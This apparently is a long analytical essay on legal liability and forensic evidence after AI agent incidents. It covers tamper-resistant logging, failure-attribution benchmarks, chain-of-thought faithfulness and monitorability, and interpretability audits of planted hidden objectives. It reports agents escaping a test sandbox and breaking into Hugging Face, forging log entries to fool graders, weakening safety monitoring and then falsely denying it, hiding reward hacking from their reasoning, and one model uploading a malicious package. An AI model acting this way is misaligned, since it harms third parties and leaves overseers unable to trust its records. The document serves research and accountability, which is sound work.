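A duty to keep logs rests on the assumption that the logs are reliable. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) object that in an incident involving AI agents "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent that expects an investigation might write a misleading explanation of its behaviour. A company that controls part of the logging system might leave out, reorder or invent entries.

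HANSARD, a proposed design, assigns logging to separate programs, called witnesses, rather than to the agents. A witness makes an entry whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The agents cannot give the witnesses instructions. Existing methods of protecting logs can prove that nobody has changed an entry, but not that every entry is there. HANSARD therefore numbers the entries in each channel, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Investigators would keep an agent's account of its own reasoning but would not treat it as evidence of a cause.

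HANSARD also addresses a weakness in the but-for test. Suppose a company runs three interchangeable scheduling agents, and agent A cancels the woman's scan. If A had not, B or C would have, so A is not a but-for cause. The same is true of B and C. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone deliberately spreads a harmful act over so many agents that no single one makes a difference.

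To detect it, investigators would re-run the incident with some of the agents removed. Let *v*(*S*) be the fall in the probability of harm when they remove the group of agents *S*, and let *A* be all the agents together. HANSARD then calculates

ρ = [v(A) − the sum of v for each agent alone] / v(A)

The following table shows the result for three agents when removing all of them would certainly have prevented the harm.

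| How the agents caused the harm | Effect of removing one agent | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them would have done it | 0 for each | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 |
| One did it and the others would not have | 1 for that agent, 0 for the others | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |
| Each had to do its part | 1 for each | (1 − 3) / 1 = −2 |

A value near 1 means the group caused the harm although no single member was necessary. Investigators can still find out which agent acted by repeating the test while holding the others to what they actually did. Agents B and C did nothing, so the re-run keeps them inactive. Removing A then prevents the cancellation, which identifies A as a cause.

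For the woman, this matters mainly if the agents belong to different companies. If one company ran all three, she could argue that its decision to deploy them was a but-for cause, whichever agent acted. If three companies each ran one agent, each company could argue that the scan would have been cancelled even without its agent.

Sardianos and colleagues would also limit what investigators may conclude from weak records. Investigators could use an account pieced together from an ordinary log only to form hypotheses. A sealed log with no gaps could support a description of what happened, but a finding about the cause would require re-runs, and naming the company responsible would require independent witnesses in different organisations. These limits are stricter than a civil court's, since a judge can find a company liable on the balance of probabilities with much less evidence. Insisting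 on them would disadvantage claimants, who have no control over how companies set up their logs.

The HANSARD paper proposes a design and lists several unsolved problems. Witnesses cannot record what agents do through a channel nobody thought to monitor. Companies often run interchangeable agents so that a service keeps working when one fails, and this innocent arrangement produces the same high ρ as a deliberate one. The re-runs may be impossible if the provider has since changed the model.

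### Finding the agent and the step

Even an honest and complete log may be too long for a person to read. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can read the log of a failed task and identify the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that required, for example, searching the web or reading files.

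The researchers defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours finding these errors, and each was unsure of about 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for finding the step. On the longest logs, of about 100 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero.

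Results have improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards to the failure. On Who&When, it named the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. The same model found the step in only 17.9 per cent of cases when it read each log all at once, so the newer model alone does not explain the gain. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a rival method that also came first in its own comparison, where every method was again markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

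Deng and colleagues did better still on a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, identifying the agent at fault in 85.4 per cent of cases and the faulty step in 80.3 per cent. But those failures are simpler because each has one known cause, whereas the gym cancellation had at least four. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each and keeping the runs that then failed.

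*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether two models could find an error inserted into an agent run. Their wrong answers mostly named a step after the error, including 105 of Claude Sonnet 5's 133 wrong answers. This bias could matter in court. If companies used such a tool to divide the cost of an accident, its results might tend to shift blame from the company whose agent made the original mistake to the one whose agent acted last, where the damage became visible.

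Reliable attribution also depends heavily on what the log contains. Who&When recorded what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this made at least 21 per cent of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. On their own benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, their best method for reading finished logs found the right step in about 30 per cent of cases. This fell to 17 per cent when they removed the inputs and the information about the system's setup.

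Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently. If one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of checking for it, they blame the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the check failed. Suppose company X's agent misreads the list of patients, company Y's agent approves the result without noticing, and the woman loses her scan. The decisive step is X's misreading under Zhang and colleagues' rule and Y's approval under Chen and colleagues' rule, even when the facts are not in dispute. A court can hold both companies liable, so it would not have to choose between the rules, but a company relying on one of these tools should know which rule the tool follows.

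Longer records are harder for people as well as models to interpret. When experts labelled failures for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their agreement on the decisive step scored 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120 steps, where 1 is complete agreement.

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested models on 50 failures with much larger records, typically as long as several books. The models had to decide whether the fault lay with the model, the software around it, the outside environment or the program that graded the task. A court would need similar categories to choose between a model developer, an agent developer and the operator of an outside system. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 on its first reading. When the researchers repeatedly told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence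 it had not yet read, its score rose to 0.608. Answers at this level can give an engineer a place to start, but they are too unreliable to decide a lawsuit.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. One earlier study blamed many failures on agents not checking their work, but found that agents often skipped the check in successful runs too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept such an explanation only if someone had restored the system to an earlier point, changed the supposed cause and let the agent continue, or had validated the attribution method against such experiments.

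### What OpenAI learned about its own agents

When a developer's own agents cause harm, few investigators are better placed than the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. To investigate, OpenAI had the models, the agents' transcripts and the records of its own computers.

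Connecting the agents with the break-in still required another company's records. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI had not noticed its own role. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to a set of stolen Hugging Face credentials. The next day, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company's log was enough by itself, which supports HANSARD's requirement for independent witnesses.

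OpenAI could then reconstruct the events in detail and list which actions came from which model. It found that an unreleased research model had done most of the work and that GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face, reconstructing the events from its side, recovered about 17,600 actions and later corrected its statement of how long the attack had lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only two and a half.

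OpenAI also let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never intended to exist, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The researchers had around 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

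The agents had also altered some of the evidence. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the alterations it saw were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts, but it could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. The agents were trying to fool the program they expected to grade their work, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive human investigators. Investigators could still be misled, because a log entry may not show the command that the agent actually ran.

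Despite this access, METR does not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI also set the scope of their work, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Someone trying to prove that the model was defective would want to know both.

The records are more helpful on whether OpenAI was careless. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity. They traced it to agents in the same kind of test, which were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. It took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed testing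 on 7 July, but the agents escaped again the next day.

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face could use these dates to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen another escape. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaw it knew about, and that the agents then used a different one that neither OpenAI nor the server software's maker knew about. A court could decide between these arguments without knowing what happened inside the model. Records of what people knew and did may therefore be more useful to a claimant than the agents' transcripts.

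The logs do not show which precaution would have been enough. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The research model's training had encouraged persistence, the server had a security flaw, and staff had let the earlier test continue. All of these probably contributed. For example, OpenAI would have to rerun the test with only solvable tasks to learn whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face.

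Another case shows how much reconstruction depends on the developer's willingness to share what it finds. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Information Age* reported in November that nobody had told the Australian government until September, so the government could hardly have requested the agent's logs before then.

In October, OpenAI described two incidents in which it knew what its agents had done but not why. According to ABC News, the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them later denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been harmlessly overpersistent but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. Its records connected the instructions with the actions and showed that the denial was false. An injured person could use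 such records to argue that the monitoring lacked a safeguard, but they would not show whether an agent was deliberately trying to escape oversight or clumsily trying to finish a task.

### Who must keep logs, and who may see them

The EU's AI Act contains the most general duty to keep such records, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities within a short deadline once they have established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

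None of these duties applies yet, so a company that deletes its agents' logs today does not breach the Act's logging rules. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

Even when the duties take effect, they may not preserve the evidence a claimant needs. For most systems, Article 12 describes the purposes the logs must serve but does not list their contents. A company might therefore keep its agents' outputs but not their inputs, and Chen and colleagues' method found the right step much less often from that kind of record. A home assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, and the Act does not treat a private person as a deployer, so the man who wanted a fitness class would be free to delete his transcript,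 at least until a legal dispute seemed likely.

Sardianos and colleagues also consider six months too short, given how slowly intrusions come to light and lawsuits proceed. If the six-month minimum had applied to the Medicare breach in June, it would have expired in December, only about three months after the government heard of the breach. Evidence could also disappear long before the AI LEAD Act's four-year limit for suing ends. The six-year retention rule in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would reduce this problem.

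The AI Act lets the authorities ask a provider for its logs but gives an injured person no right to see them. She would have to rely on court procedures, such as the Product Liability Directive's rule on disclosure. Germany's version of that rule covers only the companies she has sued. If the relevant log belongs to a third company whose agent took part in the task, she may not know whom to sue until she has seen it.

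Companies may object that long retention is expensive and that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. HANSARD would reduce both problems by having each company regularly publish a short digital fingerprint of its log and release the contents only when the law requires it. Anyone could check a released log against its fingerprint to see whether the company had changed the log. Fingerprints cost little to store for many years, but they cannot replace a log that the company has deleted.

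## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it acted

Many models write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they act, and an agent's transcript may preserve it. Suppose the scheduling agent wrote "this patient's appointment is in the way, so I will cancel it" just before it cancelled the woman's scan. Her lawyers would treat the sentence as a confession. If the agent had instead written that the appointment looked like a duplicate, the developer would present the cancellation as an innocent mistake. Either sentence could mislead a court, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that led to its action.

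### How a model produces its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A reasoning model writes its working before its answer or tool call, so it can use an intermediate result from line three when it writes line ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Over time they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

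A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The model performs many computations to produce each token, but only the token appears in the transcript. If training rewards only the final result, it favours reasoning that helps the model reach that result, whether or not the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the result.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the output. It can be unfaithful because it leaves out an influence, or because the model had already settled on an answer and then wrote steps that lead to it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) created examples of both. To get reasoning that left out an influence, the researchers added a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right but was not sure. They kept the cases in which the model switched from a wrong answer to the suggested one without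 mentioning the suggestion, and discarded only three for mentioning it. To get steps written to fit an answer, they gave a model the correct answer and asked for convincing steps towards it. According to the paper's subtitle, "metric-based detection fails where models are wrong", which is a problem for liability cases because they usually begin with a model's mistake.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what really influenced the model, so they supply the influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. This is the but-for test from tort law in miniature. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

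faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers the hint changed

If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 40 of those cases, the rate is 40 per cent.

Anthropic published the best-known early results in 2025, from tests of two models that are now old. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

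In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, hidden metadata and information the model should not have had. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

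How often the reasoning mentions an influence also depends on the type of influence. Across all the models, users' suggestions appeared in the reasoning in 53.9 per cent of the cases where they changed the answer. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An influence that looks like ordinary help, such as a user's loose instruction, may therefore be less likely to appear in the text than an obviously improper one.

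These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also uses quiz questions, which are much simpler than an agent's work in a clinic's booking system.

### What the newest models leave unwritten

The 2026 results for leading closed models mostly concern a related property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect particular features of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Written reasoning can reveal a harmful plan even when it is incomplete.

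Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but that changed with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages within ordinary-looking reasoning and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

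That limit is only partly reassuring, because models can now do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding to cancel the appointment at the top of a list takes far less thought than even the six-minute problems, so a scheduling agent could make that decision without writing anything about it in the transcript.

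The institute also told models to leave specified material out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The agent in a typical accident has had no such instruction, and the institute published no figures on how often models omit material in ordinary use. But the institute's paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than expected. The paper counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight.

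In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports OpenAI's findings that better initial training and some changes in architecture increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but together they suggest that written reasoning will become less revealing as models improve.

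A developer may also fail to notice the problem. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet.

### Google's training accident

Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

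Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

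If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. On this rough calculation, the penalty only slightly reduced the hacks the model wrote about, from 89 to 80, and quadrupled those it didn't write about, from about 11 to 46.

The penalty was probably responsible, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a second run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

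OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

A model's training history affects how much weight a court can give an innocent-looking transcript. If the scheduling agent's developer had penalised its model for writing about other patients' appointments, the absence of such remarks would be weak evidence that the agent had not considered those appointments. A claimant who obtains disclosure should therefore ask for the reasoning and also ask whether any reward or penalty in training depended on it.

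### A stated plan as evidence

Written reasoning can still be very useful, because models often need it for difficult work. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models generate intermediate steps has led to particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. An agent that plans a long series of actions will probably write down at least part of the plan.

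The text also affects what the model does next. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99 per cent of the answers. The researchers then inserted a first-person instruction to avoid Einstein into the reasoning. Across 50 such lists, insertions of this kind made the expected name or item appear less often, by between 56 and 93 percentage points depending on the model and the reason given. A plan in the reasoning can therefore influence the model's decision rather than just describe one already made, though some models followed the inserted text less closely than others.

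Reading the reasoning also helps people catch misconduct. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better in practice than watching actions alone, and that frontier models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than checking actions and outputs. In the Hugging Face incident, METR recognised the false log entries it found partly because the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, describes this visibility as a "new and fragile opportunity".

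In the woman's case, a sentence in the agent's reasoning about cancelling her appointment to free a slot would support a finding that the agent removed her as a means to its goal. The finding would be stronger if the log showed that the agent looked up the first patient, sent the cancellation and immediately requested the freed slot. A written plan deserves much less weight if the agent's actions contradict it.

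The sentence would also help her prove negligence, because it shows that a warning existed before the harm. If the agent wrote its plan ten seconds before acting on it, a program that read the reasoning could have stopped the cancellation. OpenAI monitors both reasoning and actions inside the company, and has extended misalignment monitoring based on that system to all external use of Astra that involves tools. A developer without any such monitor would struggle to argue that the precaution was impractical, although its cost and false alarm rate would still matter.

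Courts should be more careful with facts that the agent asserts. If its reasoning includes the sentence "the clinic has authorised me to move other patients", that is some evidence that the agent treated the cancellation as permitted, but it does not prove that the clinic gave permission. The clinic's records can settle that point. If they contain no authorisation, the sentence suggests an error by the agent rather than a defence for its developer.

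### What silence is worth

The hint experiments are most relevant when one side relies on something the reasoning does not mention. Suppose the developer blames the man's instruction to get an earlier scan "whatever it takes", and the man replies that the agent's reasoning never mentioned those words. The strength of his reply depends on how often the model mentions influences of this kind.

Let *p* be the probability that the words influenced the cancellation, as the court sees it before reading the reasoning, and *m* the rate at which the model mentions such an influence when it is real. If the model never mentions an influence that is absent, then silence changes the probability to

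p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

The following table starts from a probability of 60 per cent and borrows mention rates from the experiments.

| Where the mention rate comes from | Mention rate | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to exploit hints, 2025 | under 2% | about 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 25% | 53% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, 2026 | 39.7% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 2026 | 89.9% | 13% |

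Silence in the written reasoning does not rule out the influence in any of these cases, but it can still change the outcome of a close one. The developer's claim about the man's words remains more likely than not with the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but falls just below that threshold with the rate for Seed-1.6-Flash. No court should apply these percentages directly, because they come from quiz questions and vary with the kind of hint. But they show that anyone relying on silence needs evidence about the particular model.

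Some of that evidence may already exist. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are, and that under the EU's code of practice developers report this in a filing to the European Commission's AI Office. A claimant would still need a way to obtain the filing.

A longer transcript is not necessarily more complete. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but in Anthropic's 2025 experiments unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning. A developer therefore cannot show that something did not influence the model merely by producing 50 pages of reasoning that do not mention it.

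### Explanations written afterwards

People often ask an agent why it did something. The model generates its answer after the fact, and that answer may have little connection with what produced the action. The model may no longer have the relevant messages if the agent software has since summarised them.

Hao and colleagues tested such explanations by asking the models why they had left Einstein or another expected item off the list. The inserted reasoning had given either a mild reason, such as propagandists' use of Einstein's name, or an extreme one, a declared hatred of humans. The three models acknowledged the inserted reasoning in 14, 35 and 71 per cent of their answers when the reason was mild, and in 1, 5 and 18 per cent when it was extreme. When they did not acknowledge it, they usually gave an unrelated, respectable reason, such as wanting to include a variety of fields.

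The experiment is an imperfect model of an accident because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence themselves, and counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it repeated the inserted reason and treated it as the model's own. A court should still worry that the models gave the true explanation least often when it was most damaging.

In the fitness-class case, the strength of the agent's explanation as evidence depends on when the agent wrote it. If the agent wrote that it wanted to test the booking system before it sent the cancellation, that is fairly good evidence for The Next Web's version. The explanation is much weaker evidence if it first appeared when the user asked what had happened, and the sequence of commands would then be a better guide. Denials call for the same caution. OpenAI found that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

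An explanation given after the event can still help an investigation, because it may mention a file, a stored memory or an earlier instruction that someone can check. The man could ask the scheduling agent which list it consulted and compare the answer with the log. If they agree, the log is the evidence, and the explanation only helped him find the right entry.

### When the full text is missing

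Many providers of closed models show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so users and claimants often cannot read the original. Hao and colleagues had to exclude closed models from their experiment for this reason, and Young also tested only open-weight models. Independent evidence on faithfulness is therefore scarcest for many of the models that companies are most likely to deploy.

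A summary of the model's written reasoning is a step further from the cause of the action than the reasoning itself. The program that writes it has to leave out most of the text, and may drop the one sentence about another patient's appointment. A court has good reason to ask for the original if the summary includes the plan. When the plan is missing, nobody can tell from the summary whether the model never wrote it or the program left it out.

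The final answer can be even less informative than the reasoning. In Young's experiments, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppressed what they had recognised. Part of the gap may simply be because answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody had asked the models to mention the hint. Either way, a user who saw only the answer could easily have missed the hint's influence.

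Withheld reasoning also affects how responsibility is divided between companies. If the model's developer gave the scheduling company only summaries, the developer could have monitored the full text but the scheduling company could not. The woman would need the developer's copy, which raises the same disclosure and retention problems as any other log.

Developers have a reasonable argument against showing customers all of a model's written reasoning. If every line were public, they would be under pressure to train their models to write more presentable reasoning, and Google's accident shows what such training can do. Lawsuits could create the same pressure. If courts treated an incriminating sentence as proof of a defect and a clean transcript as proof of safety, a developer could reduce its liability by training the model not to write incriminating sentences, without making it safer.

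## Looking inside the model and re-running the incident

If training can change what a model writes without changing what it does, a court needs evidence independent of the model's own account. Researchers can get it through interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, or through re-run tests, which repeat an incident many times with one factor changed. Suppose the scheduling agent wrote nothing about the patient whose scan it cancelled. Interpretability might show whether the model represented the appointment as somebody else's, and re-runs might show how often the agent would still have cancelled it after a clearer instruction.

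### Finding a feature and changing it

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in dozens of successive layers. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a refusal, a legal topic or perhaps another person's property.

To look for a feature for ownership, a researcher could write several hundred pairs of requests that differ only in whose appointment they concern, the user's own or a stranger's. She runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

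v = average activation for strangers' appointments − average activation for the user's own

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, so *v* should mostly reflect ownership. Researchers call it a steering vector, because they can add it to the activations while the model is working:

new activation = old activation + k × v

A positive *k* strengthens the feature and a negative *k* weakens it. Suppose the agent asks for permission more often when she strengthens the feature and cancels more readily when she weakens it, while a random vector of the same size has neither effect. She then has good evidence that the model uses the feature when it decides. Before the intervention, she knew only that the feature and the behaviour occurred together.

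A researcher without an initial hypothesis can use a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the original model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. She names a feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The name is her interpretation, and she still has to change the feature to find out whether it affects the model's behavior.

Steering can also produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty in *AuditBench* and found that the models often admitted to faults they did not have. A court should therefore be wary of a confession that an expert obtained by steering the model.

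### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test these tools on a model whose hidden objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers. One supposed error was that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

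Four teams then tried to find the hidden objective. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A claimant is usually in the fourth team's position, which is an argument for wide disclosure. But the experiment does not show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the training documents from which the model had learned its objective.

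*AuditBench* compares the tools more systematically. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the planted behaviour each time. It succeeded if any guess was right.

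The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the target. Tools that examined activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession.

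Interpretability helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation, and the investigator identified this through conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy and succeed in 8 of 16. But two of the tools that only prompted the model reached 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder found features directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator did not work out what they meant, a mistake an expert witness could also make.

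These results may be too favourable. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges an interpretability tool by how much it helps a second AI system predict the model's behaviour. The paper has the same limitation and says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

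### What researchers can read in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how often a single neuron, one of a model's basic computing units, responds to several unrelated things. The usual view has been that this is common, but Cammarata argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In early checks of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and roughly another 7 per cent had two related jobs. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

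Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the ship *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

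Even if Cammarata is right, understanding individual neurons isn't enough to explain an incident. A large model has a huge number of neurons, many of which are active when an agent cancels an appointment, and an investigator has to find out which of them contributed to the cancellation.

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

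One of Lindsey's reasons is a growing need for "forensic investigation" of misbehaviour, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team is making progress in translating activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A company cannot reasonably ask a court to treat a tool's output as conclusive if it would not rely on that tool to stop its own agents, though the output may be useful alongside other evidence.

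### Explaining one action

An audit like *AuditBench* tests for a tendency, while a lawsuit is about one event. Evidence that a model tends to ignore other people's bookings may show that its design was unsafe. It does not prove that this tendency caused the woman's cancellation, just as a habit of speeding does not prove that a driver was speeding during a particular crash.

To explain the cancellation itself, an investigator needs the same version of the model and the exact text it received, so that she can recalculate the activations from just before the command. She must then show that the relevant feature was active at that point, and that weakening it there reduces the likelihood of the cancellation more than an arbitrary change would. She must also connect the feature to something that matters in law. For example, a feature for "this appointment belongs to someone else" would undermine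 the defence that the agent had no way of knowing, while a feature for "hospital" would prove very little.

Anthropic's investigation of its own agents' misconduct came closer to this than most public investigations. The assessment, published in September 2026, examined incidents in which a testing partner had given Anthropic's models hacking exercises and said that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

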